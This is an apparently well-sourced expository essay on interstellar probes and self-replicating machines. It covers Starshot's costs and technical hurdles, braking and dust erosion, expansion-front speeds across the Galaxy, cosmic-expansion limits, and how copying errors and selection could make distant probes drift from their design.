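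Price is a serious obstacle. Kelvin Long, a physicist who worked on the project, says lasers cost about $100 per watt and that the price would have to fall to between one and five cents. At today's price, the beam would cost $10 trillion. A slower version would be much cheaper. *The Breakthrough Starshot System Model* (Parkin, 2018) estimates $517 million for a laser system that could send sails 19 centimetres wide at 1% of light speed, plus $8,000 of electricity per sail. This assumes lasers at $1 per watt.

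Breakthrough put Starshot on hold in 2024. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* called the plan abandoned. Philip Lubin, the physicist whose ideas it was based on, told the magazine that the $100 million never came and that his group had received less than $200,000 over eight years.

James Benford, who led the team working on the sail, disagrees. In March 2026 he wrote that Breakthrough had paused the project to seek wider support, not cancelled it. In his view, the first phase achieved its purpose of looking for fatal flaws (Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success Part I*). He estimates that this phase cost about $25 million and calls the magazine's figure of $4.5 million absurd.

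The dispute is mostly about money and what counts as success. Neither side claims anyone found a physical reason why Starshot couldn't work, or that it is nearly ready. Researchers have combined tens of lasers in a laboratory, but the design needs 100 million. Benford places the results at level 2 on the nine-level scale engineers use for new technology, meaning a worked-out concept with little or no experimental proof. Long thinks a launch was perhaps 30 or 40 years away even when the project was active.

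In late 2025, engineers from Cornell University released light sails from the International Space Station, carrying satellites the size of a computer chip that sent complete packets of data to the ground (Universe Today's *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions*). The flight tested how the sails unfolded and whether the satellites' radios worked, but no laser pushed the sails.

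### Stopping without propellant

A magnetic sail is a loop of superconducting wire. Current in the loop creates a magnetic field, which pushes against charged particles in the gas between the stars and slows the spacecraft. An electric sail does much the same with a grid of positively charged wires. Both would be tens or hundreds of kilometres wide and weigh tonnes, so they could stop a heavy ship, but a Starshot probe is too small to carry one.

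The drag on a magnetic sail weakens as the ship slows down, so slowing to an orbital speed of 10 to 100 kilometres a second would take a long time, according to *Combining Magnetic and Electric Sails for Interstellar Deceleration* (2016). The paper proposes adding an electric sail, which works better at low speeds. The thin gas between stars also limits magnetic sails. In *Universal scaling relation for magnetic sails*, Gros (2017) calculates that a ship braking with one would take around 10,000 years to reach TRAPPIST-1, a star about 40 light-years away with seven known planets. He considers the trip viable only if it doesn't matter how long it takes.

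Light from the target star could also slow a sail. The push of sunlight balances the Sun's gravity on a sail weighing 1.5 grams per square metre and exceeds it on a lighter one. A perfectly reflecting craft weighing 0.1 grams per square metre, Starshot's goal for the sail alone, could lose about 1,000 kilometres a second by flying to within five radii of a star like the Sun. To be able to stop, it could cruise at only 0.3% of light speed and would take nearly 1,300 years to reach Alpha Centauri A, which is similar to the Sun. Proxima is far too dim to stop it. In 2017 the astronomers René Heller and Michael Hippke calculated that a much thinner sail could arrive at up to 4.6% of light speed and still stop, but their example weighed less than 100 grams in total and had an area of 100,000 square metres.

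The most powerful brake may be a laser at the destination. Benford suggests using a second laser array at Mars to slow sails from Earth. At another star, somebody or something would have to build the array first, so it couldn't help the first machine to arrive, but it could make the trip much easier for later ones.

| Method | What it could carry | Speed (share of light speed) | Can it stop at the target? | Tests so far |
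|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pulse | Many tonnes | About 3% | Yes, but it needs more bombs or a lower speed | Trials with conventional explosives |
| Fusion pulse | 450 tonnes in Daedalus | 12% for a flyby | Yes, but only with far more fuel | Single pellets in a laboratory |
| Laser sail | About a gram | 10 to 20% | No | Small samples of material; unfolding in orbit |
| Magnetic or electric sail | Tonnes | Launched by another method | Yes, slowly | Mostly calculations |
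| Starlight on a sail | Grams | 0.3%, or more with thinner sails | Yes, at a bright star | Solar sails in Earth orbit, 100 to 200 times too heavy |

### Dust at high speed

Space near the Sun contains about one atom per cubic centimetre, and about a hundredth as much dust by mass. At 20% of light speed, a grain two thousandths of a millimetre wide would hit a probe with about 22 joules of energy, roughly that of an airgun pellet.

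Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016), in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, calculated the damage that interstellar dust and gas would do to a gram-scale probe made of quartz or graphite. Each dust grain that hits the probe heats a tiny spot so fast that the material there evaporates, leaving a crater. During a trip to Alpha Centauri at 20% of light speed, dust would remove at least half a millimetre from the front of the probe, and perhaps 1.5 millimetres, and would melt the material to a greater depth. Gas atoms would do much less harm, especially to graphite, which conducts heat away quickly.

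A dust grain 0.03 millimetres across could destroy the probe. Under the standard model of interstellar dust, the chance of hitting one that large is almost zero. Spacecraft and radar measurements suggest that large grains are more common near the Sun, but Hoang and colleagues still find the risk very small because the probe is narrow.

One proposal is a needle-shaped probe behind 1 to 3 millimetres of graphite, while Bailer-Jones suggests about a centimetre of shielding. Nobody has tested either design, because no experiment has fired dust at the speeds these probes would reach. Estimates of the damage vary widely. At the erosion rates in *Calculations of Particle Bombardment due to Dust and Charged Particles* (Long, 2023), a Starshot probe with a planned payload of one gram could lose between 0.006 and 6 grams in 20 years.

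Shielding is hard to fit within such a small mass limit. According to the figures in *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets* (2025), a centimetre of aluminium in front of a spacecraft only one centimetre wide weighs about 2 grams. The sail might not need a shield, because fast atoms and grains would pass through it and leave only small holes. It could also fly edge-on.

Sending many probes would reduce the risk that dust ruins the mission. In *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026), the laser launches each probe slightly faster than the one before, so the later ones catch up. The probes then use drag from interstellar gas to match speeds and fly on as a group.

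Dust is a much smaller problem for a heavy, slow ship. A centimetre of graphite across the front of a ship five metres wide would weigh about 450 kilograms, less than 0.5% of the mass of a 100-tonne ship. Each grain would also hit with 1/400 of the energy at 1% of light speed that it would have at 20%. But a very large, fast probe could absorb tens of megawatts from interstellar gas while losing almost no speed, according to *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium* (2026).

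### Ageing at low speed

Marinko points out that we have only about 50 years of experience with machines in deep space. A flight to the nearest star at 1% of light speed would last more than eight times as long.

Some ageing would happen even if the machine were switched off. Cosmic rays knock atoms out of place and can make materials brittle. Atoms also diffuse, or slowly change places, so the thin layers in a chip and the metals in a solder joint gradually mix. Tin and zinc can grow fine whiskers that cause short circuits, which have disabled several communications satellites. In a vacuum, clean metal surfaces that touch can weld together. A ship could carry repair robots, but they would age too.

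For a flight of a few centuries, cosmic rays may be less of a problem for electronics than Marinko's list suggests. Curiosity's detector absorbed about half a milligray of radiation a day on the way to Mars. (A gray measures the energy absorbed, without the sievert's weighting for biological harm.) At that rate a machine would absorb about 80 grays in 425 years, and perhaps a few times more outside the heliosphere. Manufacturers sell radiation-hardened chips rated for 1,000 grays or more, but over 75,000 years the total would be nearly 14,000 grays. The chips' ratings also come from short tests, so they are a poor guide to how chips would perform while ageing in other ways.

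Heat can reverse some radiation damage. In December 2023 engineers warmed JunoCam, a camera orbiting Jupiter, after radiation had spoiled its pictures, and the pictures became clear again for a time. Diffusion nearly stops at very low temperatures, so a ship might keep its equipment cold for most of the flight and warm it occasionally to reverse radiation damage. Adding lead to tin largely prevents whiskers.

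One of Marinko's readers suggested embedding the probe in ice to block radiation. A shell three metres thick around a machine five metres wide would weigh about 580 tonnes, nearly six times as much as a 100-tonne seed. The ship could drop the ice before braking but would still have to accelerate it.

Power also runs out. The plutonium in Voyager 1's generator loses half its strength every 88 years, so after 425 years 3 or 4% would be left. Americium-241, which European engineers are developing as a substitute, would still have half its strength. A large ship could carry a reactor and start it near the end of the flight, if the reactor still worked.

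Sending spare probes would help on flights of a few centuries. Suppose half the surviving probes failed every 50 years. About one in 360 would survive a flight of 425 years, so a fleet of 1,000 could expect to deliver two or three. If the flight took ten times as long, even a billion billion probes would probably all fail. Ivliev's plan to launch many slow probes and accept heavy losses makes sense for the nearest stars at around 1% of light speed, but a flight of thousands of years would need machines that last much longer or can renew their own parts. A shared design flaw could also disable the whole fleet at once.

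Navigation looks easier, because a probe can work out its position from the apparent shifts of nearby stars or from the regular X-ray pulses of spinning neutron stars. A Chinese experiment in Earth orbit used the pulses to find its position to within a few tens of kilometres.

None of these remedies has kept a complex machine working for even a century in space. Engineers can speed up some kinds of ageing with heat and radiation, but they can't be sure that a year in an oven reproduces 400 years in the cold. A repair workshop would be more convincing, because it could deal with failures that nobody had predicted. It would need a stock of materials and the ability to make most of its own parts, so a seed factory with high closure might survive the journey better than a simpler probe.

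### Mass or speed

The fastest spacecraft designs could not deliver a seed factory, which may weigh 100 tonnes or more and must stop before it can build anything. These designs carry only about a gram and have no way to stop.

Gram-scale probes travelling at 10 to 20% of light speed look possible if lasers become vastly cheaper and engineers solve the problems with the sail. Benford thinks laser sails are the only way to send probes to the stars this century. But a gram-scale probe would leave Proxima Centauri within hours of arriving and could not make anything there.

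A laser array could also send heavier machines at lower speeds. Benford reports that, for a system designed to keep costs down, speed falls with the fourth root of mass, so a craft 10,000 times as heavy travels a tenth as fast. If 1 gram reaches 20% of light speed, then 10 kilograms would reach 2% and 100 tonnes would reach 0.2%. The 100-tonne craft would take over 2,000 years to reach Proxima Centauri and would need a sail many kilometres wide. This extrapolates a long way from a rule for tiny probes, but it shows that a heavy craft would not necessarily need a fusion engine. It could carry a magnetic sail to slow down. The main doubt is whether it would still work on arrival.

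A ship flying at Voyager 1's speed would need no new engine, but it would have to keep itself working for 75,000 years. Fusion could shorten the flight. With an exhaust speed of 3% of light speed, a ship could deliver 100 tonnes to Proxima Centauri in 142 years and stop there. It would start at 740 tonnes, less than twice the mass of the International Space Station. Nobody has built such an engine, and the engine's own weight would reduce the cargo, perhaps by a lot. To travel at 10% of light speed, the ship would need a starting mass of about 79,000 tonnes, which only a civilisation with a large industry in space could provide.

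A seed factory of about 100 tonnes would therefore most plausibly travel at 1 to 5% of light speed if fusion engines work, and at a few tenths of a per cent if they don't. A fusion ship would have to last two to nine times as long as Voyager 1 has so far, and a slower ship a thousand years or more.

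## How fast and how far could self-copying probes spread?

The estimates in this section assume a probe that can travel to another star, stop there and build a complete copy of itself. They fail if any of these abilities is missing. For example, a factory that relied on imported parts and arrived with enough for ten copies could start a chain of factories 10 light-years apart, but the chain would end after 100 light-years, a thousandth of the way across the Galaxy.

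### The speed of the expansion front

The expansion front is the outer edge of the region that the probes have reached. Suppose a probe flies a distance *d* to a new star at speed *v*, then spends a time *T* building a copy that flies on. Each hop moves the front forward by *d* and takes *d*/*v* + *T*, so the speed of the front is

*V* = *d* / (*d*/*v* + *T*)

If each probe flies 10 light-years at 10% of light speed, which takes 100 years, and then spends 500 years building copies, the front advances 10 light-years every 600 years, or about 1.7% of light speed. The Galaxy's disc is about 100,000 light-years across, so crossing it takes 10,000 hops, or 6 million years.

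| Cruising speed (share of light speed) | Building time | Time per 10-light-year hop | Time to cross 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 years | 600 years | 6 million years |
| 10% | 1,000 years | 1,100 years | 11 million years |
| 1% | 500 years | 1,500 years | 15 million years |
| 0.2% | 500 years | 5,500 years | 55 million years |
| 10% | 10,000 years | 10,100 years | about 100 million years |

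The 1,000-year row fits the schedule of Freitas's 1980 design, from the seed's landing to the first new ship.

The Galaxy is roughly 10 billion years old, so even the slowest of these crossings would take about 1% of its age. Real probes would have to zigzag from star to star, but doubling the distance would only double the times. At Voyager 1's speed, the crossing would take about 1.8 billion years, if each machine still worked after a 176,000-year flight.

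Longer hops speed up the spread a great deal when building is slow. If building takes 10,000 years and each hop is 1,000 light-years, a probe travelling at 10% of light speed would spend as long flying as building. The front would move at 5% of light speed and cross the Galaxy in 2 million years instead of 100 million. But each probe would have to survive a 10,000-year flight.

### Why distance soon sets the pace

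If every factory makes one copy per 600-year cycle, the number of factories doubles each cycle. After 38 doublings, or just under 23,000 years, there would be about 275 billion, roughly one for every star in the Galaxy. But the front would have moved only 380 light-years by then, and far fewer stars lie within that distance.

Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, counts 52 stars within 15 light-years of Earth. At that density, a sphere with a radius of 160 light-years contains about 63,000 stars. The front reaches that radius after 16 cycles, when doubling has produced about 65,500 factories. So after less than 10,000 years there is a factory for every star within reach, and most new probes have no empty star nearby. The number of occupied stars then grows roughly with the cube of time, and later with the square, once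 the front has spread through the full thickness of the disc.

Making ten copies at each stop instead of one would therefore speed up the spread for the first few thousand years but change little afterwards. Building time continues to matter because it delays the front at every hop.

Growing populations of settlers are also limited by how fast they can spread. Wiley describes a model by McInnes (2002) in which a population grows by 1% a year and spreads out to avoid crowding. The radius of its territory must then grow by a third of a per cent a year. At a radius of 300 light-years, the edge would have to move outward at the speed of light, so the population could no longer avoid crowding. If the edge can move at only 5% of light speed, this happens at 15 light-years. McInnes concluded that such a society would collapse unless its growth levelled off. Machines could avoid the problem if they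 were programmed to stop copying once a system had a factory.

### What gravity assists add

A fleet of fixed size explores the Galaxy slowly, even with fast ships. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (Nicholson and Forgan, 2013) cites a simulation by Bjørk (2007) in which eight probes, each carrying eight smaller ones, took 292 million years to visit about 4% of the Galaxy at 10% of light speed. Nicholson and Forgan examined how much copying would help much slower probes that could gain speed from the stars they passed.

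In a gravity assist, or slingshot, a probe swings around a star and leaves in a different direction, at the same speed relative to the star. Its velocity changes by

Δ*v* = 2*u* sin(*δ*/2)

where *u* is its speed relative to the star and *δ* is the angle through which its path bends. Because the star is itself orbiting the centre of the Galaxy, a well-chosen bend leaves the probe moving faster through the Galaxy than before. *The Effect of Probe Dynamics on Galactic Exploration Timescales* (2012) had found that slingshots could make a single probe's tour about 100 times shorter.

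Nicholson and Forgan simulated probes exploring boxes of up to 200,000 stars, packed about eight times as densely as those near the Sun. The probes started at 0.003% of light speed, about half the speed of Voyager 1, and released a copy at every star. When probes always went to the nearest unvisited star under ordinary powered flight, copying cut the time to explore the largest box from about 10 billion years to between 5 and 10 million years. When they also used gravitational slingshots, copying cut it from 100 million years to about 1 million. Choosing the star that offered the biggest boost worked less well, because the probes had to travel farther.

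The largest box is about 190 light-years wide, and crossing it at the starting speed takes 6.4 million years. The powered probes took about that long to visit every star, so copying had removed almost all delay beyond the time needed to cross the box.

Visiting the last 1% of stars added about 40% to the total time for powered probes and nearly tripled it for slingshot probes. In the model, every probe has instant access to every other probe's destination, and the first to claim a star keeps it. A distant probe could therefore claim one of the last stars while a much closer probe was still on its way elsewhere. Nicholson and Forgan suggest giving the star to the closest probe instead.

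The model also leaves out the time needed to build copies, because it assumes that each probe gathers material from the gas between the stars and builds its copy in flight. That looks unrealistic for anything as heavy as a seed factory. Over 10 light-years, a scoop would sweep up less than two thousandths of a gram of dust per square metre, so collecting 100 tonnes of it would take a scoop nearly 300 kilometres wide. The slingshot probes also never slow down, so they couldn't mine the planets they photograph.

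Nicholson and Forgan extrapolate from the box to the whole Galaxy and suggest that exploring it would take about 100 million years with powered flight and 10 million with slingshots. The powered figure can't be right, because crossing 100,000 light-years at 0.003% of light speed takes 3.3 billion years. The slingshot figure requires an average of 1% of light speed, which is about the most they think slingshots around Sun-like stars can provide. In the box, exploration by slingshot probes advanced at an average of about 0.02% of light speed. At that rate, they would cross the Galaxy in about 500 million years, still well within its age.

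### How an expansion can stall

The discussion so far has assumed that every probe produces a successor. Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, asked what would happen if many settlements never sent anyone further. He used percolation theory, the mathematics of how things spread through a network when some of its points are blocked.

In Wiley's account of the model, each new colony has a one-in-three chance of being the type that founds others, and its type never changes. A star has about five neighbours within range, so an early colony that spreads will found, on average, between one and two others that also spread. Later colonies found fewer because some of their neighbours are already occupied.

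The expansion can continue indefinitely only if a colony's chance of spreading exceeds a critical value, which is about 31% for the cubic grid in Landis's example. Below that value, colonies that don't spread eventually surround all those that would, and the expansion stops. Even above it, the expansion leaves gaps where colonies that don't spread enclose unsettled stars. Landis's one-in-three chance is barely above the critical value, so an expansion can easily stall through bad luck.

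Wiley ran two modified versions of the model, and the gaps filled in both. In one, colonies died after 20 time steps. When a colony in the surrounding shell died, its star became free again, and settlers from inside could get out through the hole. In the other, each colony had a 1% chance per step of switching between spreading and not spreading. Any chance above zero eventually fills the gaps. If colonies die too quickly, though, the expansion dies out before it can fill them.

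I find Wiley's version more plausible because a shell must hold for millions of years to keep a region empty, and no human society has kept one policy for even a small fraction of that time.

The model also keeps the stars still. Real stars drift past one another, often at tens of kilometres a second. At 30 kilometres a second, a star moves 10 light-years relative to its neighbours in 100,000 years, so a surrounded colony would gradually acquire new neighbours. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2019) simulated settlement with this motion and the shear caused by stars orbiting the Galaxy at different rates. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, reports that the team still expected empty regions, partly because some worlds suit settlers much better than others. The team calls this the Aurora effect, after Kim Stanley Robinson's novel about a failed attempt to settle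 another planetary system.

### Settlers and machines

Kipping thinks the Aurora effect would plausibly be weaker for machines, which don't need a habitable planet. If only one star in 100 had a world that suited settlers, those stars would typically be about 4.6 times as far apart as stars in general. A 10-light-year trip would become 46 light-years, which a ship with a shorter range could not make. Settlers must also raise enough people to found the next colony, and those people must want to leave.

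Self-copying probes need raw materials, and Ellery expects them to seek out systems with high enough metallicity, the share of elements heavier than helium. These elements are scarcer in the galaxy's outer disc and much scarcer in the halo of old stars around it, so probes might pass over many of the stars there.

Some probes would fail, so an expansion would continue only if each factory produced, on average, more than one working successor. If nine probes in ten failed, a factory that launched one every 500 years would take about 5,000 years on average to produce a working successor, and crossing the Galaxy at 10% of light speed would take about 50 million years instead of 6 million. Random failures would leave no permanent gaps, because another probe could try the same star later, but a design that could not work around a common type of star would fail at every star of that type.

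### Sending probes to other galaxies

Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light-years away. At 10% of light speed, a probe would take 25 million years to get there, with almost nowhere to stop on the way. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that the distance mainly adds travel time, and that a civilisation able to settle other stars could launch probes to every galaxy within reach.

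Their plan begins by taking Mercury apart. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels, mine the planet and turn about half of it into solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Each batch of material takes five years to process into collectors, which then power more mining. Because this growth is exponential, the work takes 31 years, and most of the material is mined in the last four.

The collectors then power fixed launchers, such as magnetic guns or lasers, so the probes need no propellant to accelerate. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself, including its artificial intelligence and manipulator arms. Armstrong and Sandberg chose this mass partly by comparison with acorns, which can weigh a gram and grow into trees that make more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, based on Freitas's design.

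The probes would use rockets only for braking. The table gives the number of probes and how long the collectors would have to gather sunlight to power the whole launch, if they turned a third of that sunlight into useful energy and half of that energy reached the probes.

| Brake | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Probes | Galaxies | Collecting time, 30-gram machine | Collecting time, 500-tonne machine |
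|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 230 million | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 1.5 billion | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 165 billion | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 165 billion | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The masses in the table are for probes carrying the 30-gram machine. Probes without a brake would rely on cosmic expansion to slow down, which would work only for the most distant galaxies. At 99% of light speed, Armstrong and Sandberg allot 40 probes to each galaxy because dust would destroy most of them over the longest distances. At the lower speeds, they allot two.

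The six hours in the title apply to the fusion version, which needs about 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. The world would take more than 2 billion years to use that much energy at its present rate, so the amount seems small only to a civilisation that already captures most of the Sun's output.

Braking seems to be the weakest part of the plan. The fusion probe slows from 80% of light speed by burning nearly all its 15 tonnes, engine included, until only the 30-gram machine is left. The calculation assumes an exhaust speed of 8.4% of light speed. At the 3% used for fusion engines in the previous section, the probe would need a starting mass of about 240 billion tonnes to deliver the 30-gram machine. A 15-tonne probe with the slower exhaust could stop from 37% of light speed, if it could still burn its own engine. Armstrong and Sandberg leave out magnetic sails, which might brake much better.

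The machine must also still work after a flight of millions of years to the nearest galaxies or billions to the farthest. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that it can lie inert for most of the flight and repair minor damage. Both assumptions are much less plausible for a 30-gram machine than for a large ship with a workshop.

If those problems could be solved, probes could fly directly to their targets instead of hopping from one to the next. Armstrong and Sandberg think two or three generations of copying would be enough to reach nearly every accessible star. With so few generations, building time would hardly slow the expansion, and its front would move almost as fast as the probes.

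### The limit set by cosmic expansion

Gravity holds together galaxies and small groups of galaxies, such as our Local Group. The space between groups is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a probe sent to another group has to catch up with galaxies that are moving away.

Astronomers simplify the problem with comoving distance, which divides out the expansion. A galaxy that is a billion light-years away today stays at a comoving distance of about a billion light-years, however far it recedes. The scale factor *a*(*t*) gives the size of the universe at time *t* relative to today, when it equals 1. In the form Kipping uses, something moving at speed *v* relative to the galaxies around it covers a comoving distance of

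χ = ∫ *v* d*t* / *a*(*t*)

from its departure to its arrival. As *a* grows, each year of flight covers less comoving distance.

Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that nothing leaving today can reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, less than 5% of those we can observe. The limit exists because cosmic distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. If they already did, light leaving now would cross space that now spans 8.7 billion light-years in the first 12 billion years, half as much in the next 12 billion, and so on, and the total would never exceed 17.3 billion light-years. Ord's figure of 16.5 billion uses the measured expansion rate instead.

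If a probe keeps the same speed relative to the galaxies it passes, *v* is constant and comes outside the integral. At half the speed of light, the probe travels half as far as light, or 8.25 billion light-years. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the probe can reach an eighth of the volume that light can.

A coasting probe covers less distance because it loses speed relative to the galaxies around it. It keeps entering regions where the galaxies are already moving away from its starting point in the same direction as the probe. For a slow probe, *v* falls in proportion to 1/*a*, so the integral contains 1/*a*² instead of 1/*a*. This cuts the final distance roughly in half.

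| Speed (share of light speed) | Radius at constant speed (billion light-years) | Share of light's volume | Galaxies at constant speed | Radius when coasting (billion light-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 16.3 | 97% | 19 billion | 13.3 |
| 80% | 13.2 | 51% | 10 billion | 7.6 |
| 50% | 8.25 | 12.5% | 2.5 billion | 4.0 |
| 10% | 1.65 | 0.1% | 20 million | 0.8 |

The coasting distances for the three higher speeds come from Armstrong and Sandberg, who use slightly different cosmological values. Their galaxy counts are also lower because they include only bright galaxies.

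Self-copying probes could avoid most of the speed lost while coasting by stopping at galaxies on the way and launching successors at full speed. Crossing a gap of 10 million light-years at 10% of light speed takes 100 million years, so even a 10,000-year stop would hardly slow their spread.

The simple scaling no longer holds at lower speeds. Ord says that below about 2% of light speed, the number of reachable galaxies depends heavily on how galaxies cluster near our own. At about 0.2%, the speed estimated earlier for a 100-tonne craft pushed by a laser, a probe leaving from here would barely escape the Milky Way.

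About three galaxies pass out of reach each year, but Ord estimates that waiting a million years to launch probes would lose only 0.02% of those now reachable, and waiting a billion years about 20%. If better engineering made the probes even 1% faster, they could reach about 3% more volume, enough to make up for a delay of more than 100 million years. After about 150 billion years, nothing could travel from the Local Group to another group, so only the Local Group's 55 or so galaxies would remain within reach.

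These limits hold only if dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. In 2024 and 2025 the DESI galaxy survey found hints that it may be weakening, but the evidence is not conclusive. If the expansion kept accelerating more gently, the limit would be more distant. If it stopped accelerating for good, there would be no upper limit on how far a probe could travel, and its range would depend on how long it and its successors could keep working.

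## Would distant machines keep to their design and answer to people?

If each probe travelled 10 light-years before building the next, a probe on the far side of the Galaxy would be roughly the 10,000th in its line. The original builders would presumably want it to keep to their design and accept new orders. Accurate copying could preserve the design without contact with home. Giving orders would be harder, because they would have to arrive in time to matter.

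### Errors in the description

A self-replicating machine copies its description every time it reproduces, and some bits may change. Ellery and Eiben write in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* that space systems routinely achieve an error rate of one bit in a billion, and that self-replicating machines should aim for one in 10¹⁵.

Suppose the description has 10¹² bits, or 125 gigabytes, and copying meets that stricter target. After 10,000 successive copies, the expected number of errors is

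10¹² × 10,000 / 10¹⁵ = 10

Most of the ten might be harmless, but one in the wrong place could disable a furnace or a safety check.

Majority voting removes nearly all such errors. The machine stores three copies of the description and, wherever they disagree, uses the version that two of them share. An error survives only if the same bit flips in two copies in the same generation. If the errors are independent, the chance is 3 × (10⁻¹⁵)², or 3 × 10⁻³⁰, for each bit. Over 10,000 generations, the chance of any error in the description is about 3 in 100 trillion. Even if the machines built 275 billion factories, one for every star in the Galaxy, the chance of any uncorrected error among them would be less than one in a million.

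Engineers have more efficient codes than storing everything three times. One that spacecraft use adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data and can repair up to 16 wrong symbols in each block. Ellery and Eiben suggest nesting several codes, because the overhead rises slowly while the error rate falls exponentially.

Storage could be a bigger problem than accuracy if the machine has to make its memory from local rock. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, favours magnetic-core memory, which is made of small magnetic rings threaded with wire and was used in the Apollo guidance computer. The denser of his two versions holds 2.5 million bits per cubic metre, so three copies of a 10¹²-bit description would fill 1.2 million cubic metres, slightly more than the Empire State Building. A machine with this kind of memory would need a much shorter description.

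### Errors that codes cannot fix

Codes protect information, but they do not stop tools from wearing, measurements from drifting or materials from losing purity. A blog essay, *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), points out that these physical errors need measurement and testing instead. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the example of a robot arm with a construction fault, which might build other arms with the same fault even if the blueprint is perfect.

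Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that faults of this kind could end a line of probes without a single bit changing. He takes the idea of *error catastrophe* from biology. Ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins, themselves contain proteins, so each generation of ribosomes helps to make the next. If their accuracy is below a critical threshold, each generation is less accurate than the last until protein production collapses. Above the threshold, the error rate stabilises, as it normally does in living cells.

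Kowald illustrates the collapse with a simple model. The condition of the *n*th generation is *S* = *q*ⁿ, where *q* is the share of function that survives each copying. The time needed to build a copy is

*T* = *k* / (*S* − *S*_d)

where *k* sets the overall pace and *S*_d is the condition at which copying stops altogether. He assumes that each copying loses 5% of function, that copying stops at 10%, and that the first copy takes 500 years. With hops of 5 light-years at 1% of light speed, the probes cover their first 100 light-years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000. The line fails after 45 generations and never gets beyond 225 light-years.

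This result depends heavily on the 5% loss at each copying. If the loss were 0.01% instead, the line would last about 23,000 generations and could travel 115,000 light-years, which is more than the width of the Galaxy.

The model also assumes that losses always accumulate. Suppose a machine whose parts are off by *e* makes parts that are off by *ae* + *b*, where *a* multiplies the old error and *b* is the new error. Let *b* be a thousandth of a millimetre. If *a* is one half, the error never exceeds two thousandths of a millimetre. If *a* is 1.1, it passes a millimetre within 50 generations. Imperfect copying therefore doesn't make the error grow without limit as long as *a* stays below 1.

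Machines could keep their parts accurate from one generation to the next by checking them against something their parents did not make, such as the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same at every star. Human toolmakers have also made things more accurate than their tools. In the 19th century Joseph Whitworth promoted a method of producing flat metal plates by working three of them against one another in turn, with no flat plate to start from. Ellery similarly replies to Kowald that precise measurement and calibration could maintain quality over the generations.

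Kowald accepts that a probe could avoid the catastrophe but thinks nobody would choose to build one that did. Accurate machines need more inspection equipment and reject more parts, so they take longer to copy themselves. Builders who live a few thousand years at most would care little about probes that need 40,000 years to travel 200 light-years, and would choose less accurate ones that copy themselves faster. His curve for this trade-off has no numbers, so it doesn't show how much time the lower accuracy would save. If it saved only a few years per copy, even impatient builders might prefer the more accurate machine.

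Faults that all the copies share are harder to deal with, because voting can't detect them. On the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the backup guidance unit failed and the main one followed a fraction of a second later, because both ran the same faulty software. The rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. A self-replicating probe might carry a flaw that causes a failure only after 3,000 years, and perfect copying would pass it to every descendant.

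### When errors become evolution

An error leads to evolution if descendants inherit it and it affects how many copies they make. Price's equation, from population genetics, expresses this exactly when copies inherit a trait faithfully:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies a machine makes, and a bar marks an average. The average trait changes only if the trait varies together with the number of copies. A new casing colour would therefore spread no faster than the original. The essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* uses the equation to argue that things can replicate and compete without evolving.

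A change that saved time would be different. Suppose a probe inherited a fault that made it skip some inspections, so that it built a copy in 450 years instead of 500. With 100-year flights, its line would advance 10 light-years every 550 years instead of every 600. After a million years it would be about 1,500 light-years ahead of the others and would have reached the empty stars there first. Selection would act mostly at the front, where there are still empty stars, and would favour anything that shortened the stops, including the loss of a safety check.

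According to *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, von Neumann wanted his machines to survive some mutations and pass them on because he was interested in how simple machines could evolve into complicated ones. Ellery and Eiben conclude that a machine that can copy itself can't necessarily evolve. They draw on *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015), which examined 170 self-copying programs in Avida, a computer world where such programs compete for memory and processing time. To prevent evolution, they suggest a design in which every mutation stops the machine from copying itself.

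The physicist Frank Tipler proposed something similar in 1980. Wiley suggests that a checksum, a number calculated from the whole description, might be enough. A new machine would recalculate the number and stay switched off if it didn't match. Wiley also estimates that filling the Galaxy would mean copying machines about 100 billion times, while the human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime. He therefore puts the risk of a runaway line at about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer, before allowing for good engineering. The comparison understates the danger, because an immune system destroys many abnormal cells and a cancer normally dies with its host. A runaway line of probes would have no host and perhaps nothing nearby to stop it.

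### Probes that consume other probes

A finished probe contains refined metal, motors and computers, so a mutant that took other probes apart could skip much of the mining. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, asked whether such predators would greatly reduce the number of probes. He linked 500 simulated stars in a network and gave each one a population of prey, *R*, and predators, *P*. Leaving out the traffic between stars, his equations have the form

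d*R*/d*t* = *gR*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *hRP*

d*P*/d*t* = *jRP* − *mP*

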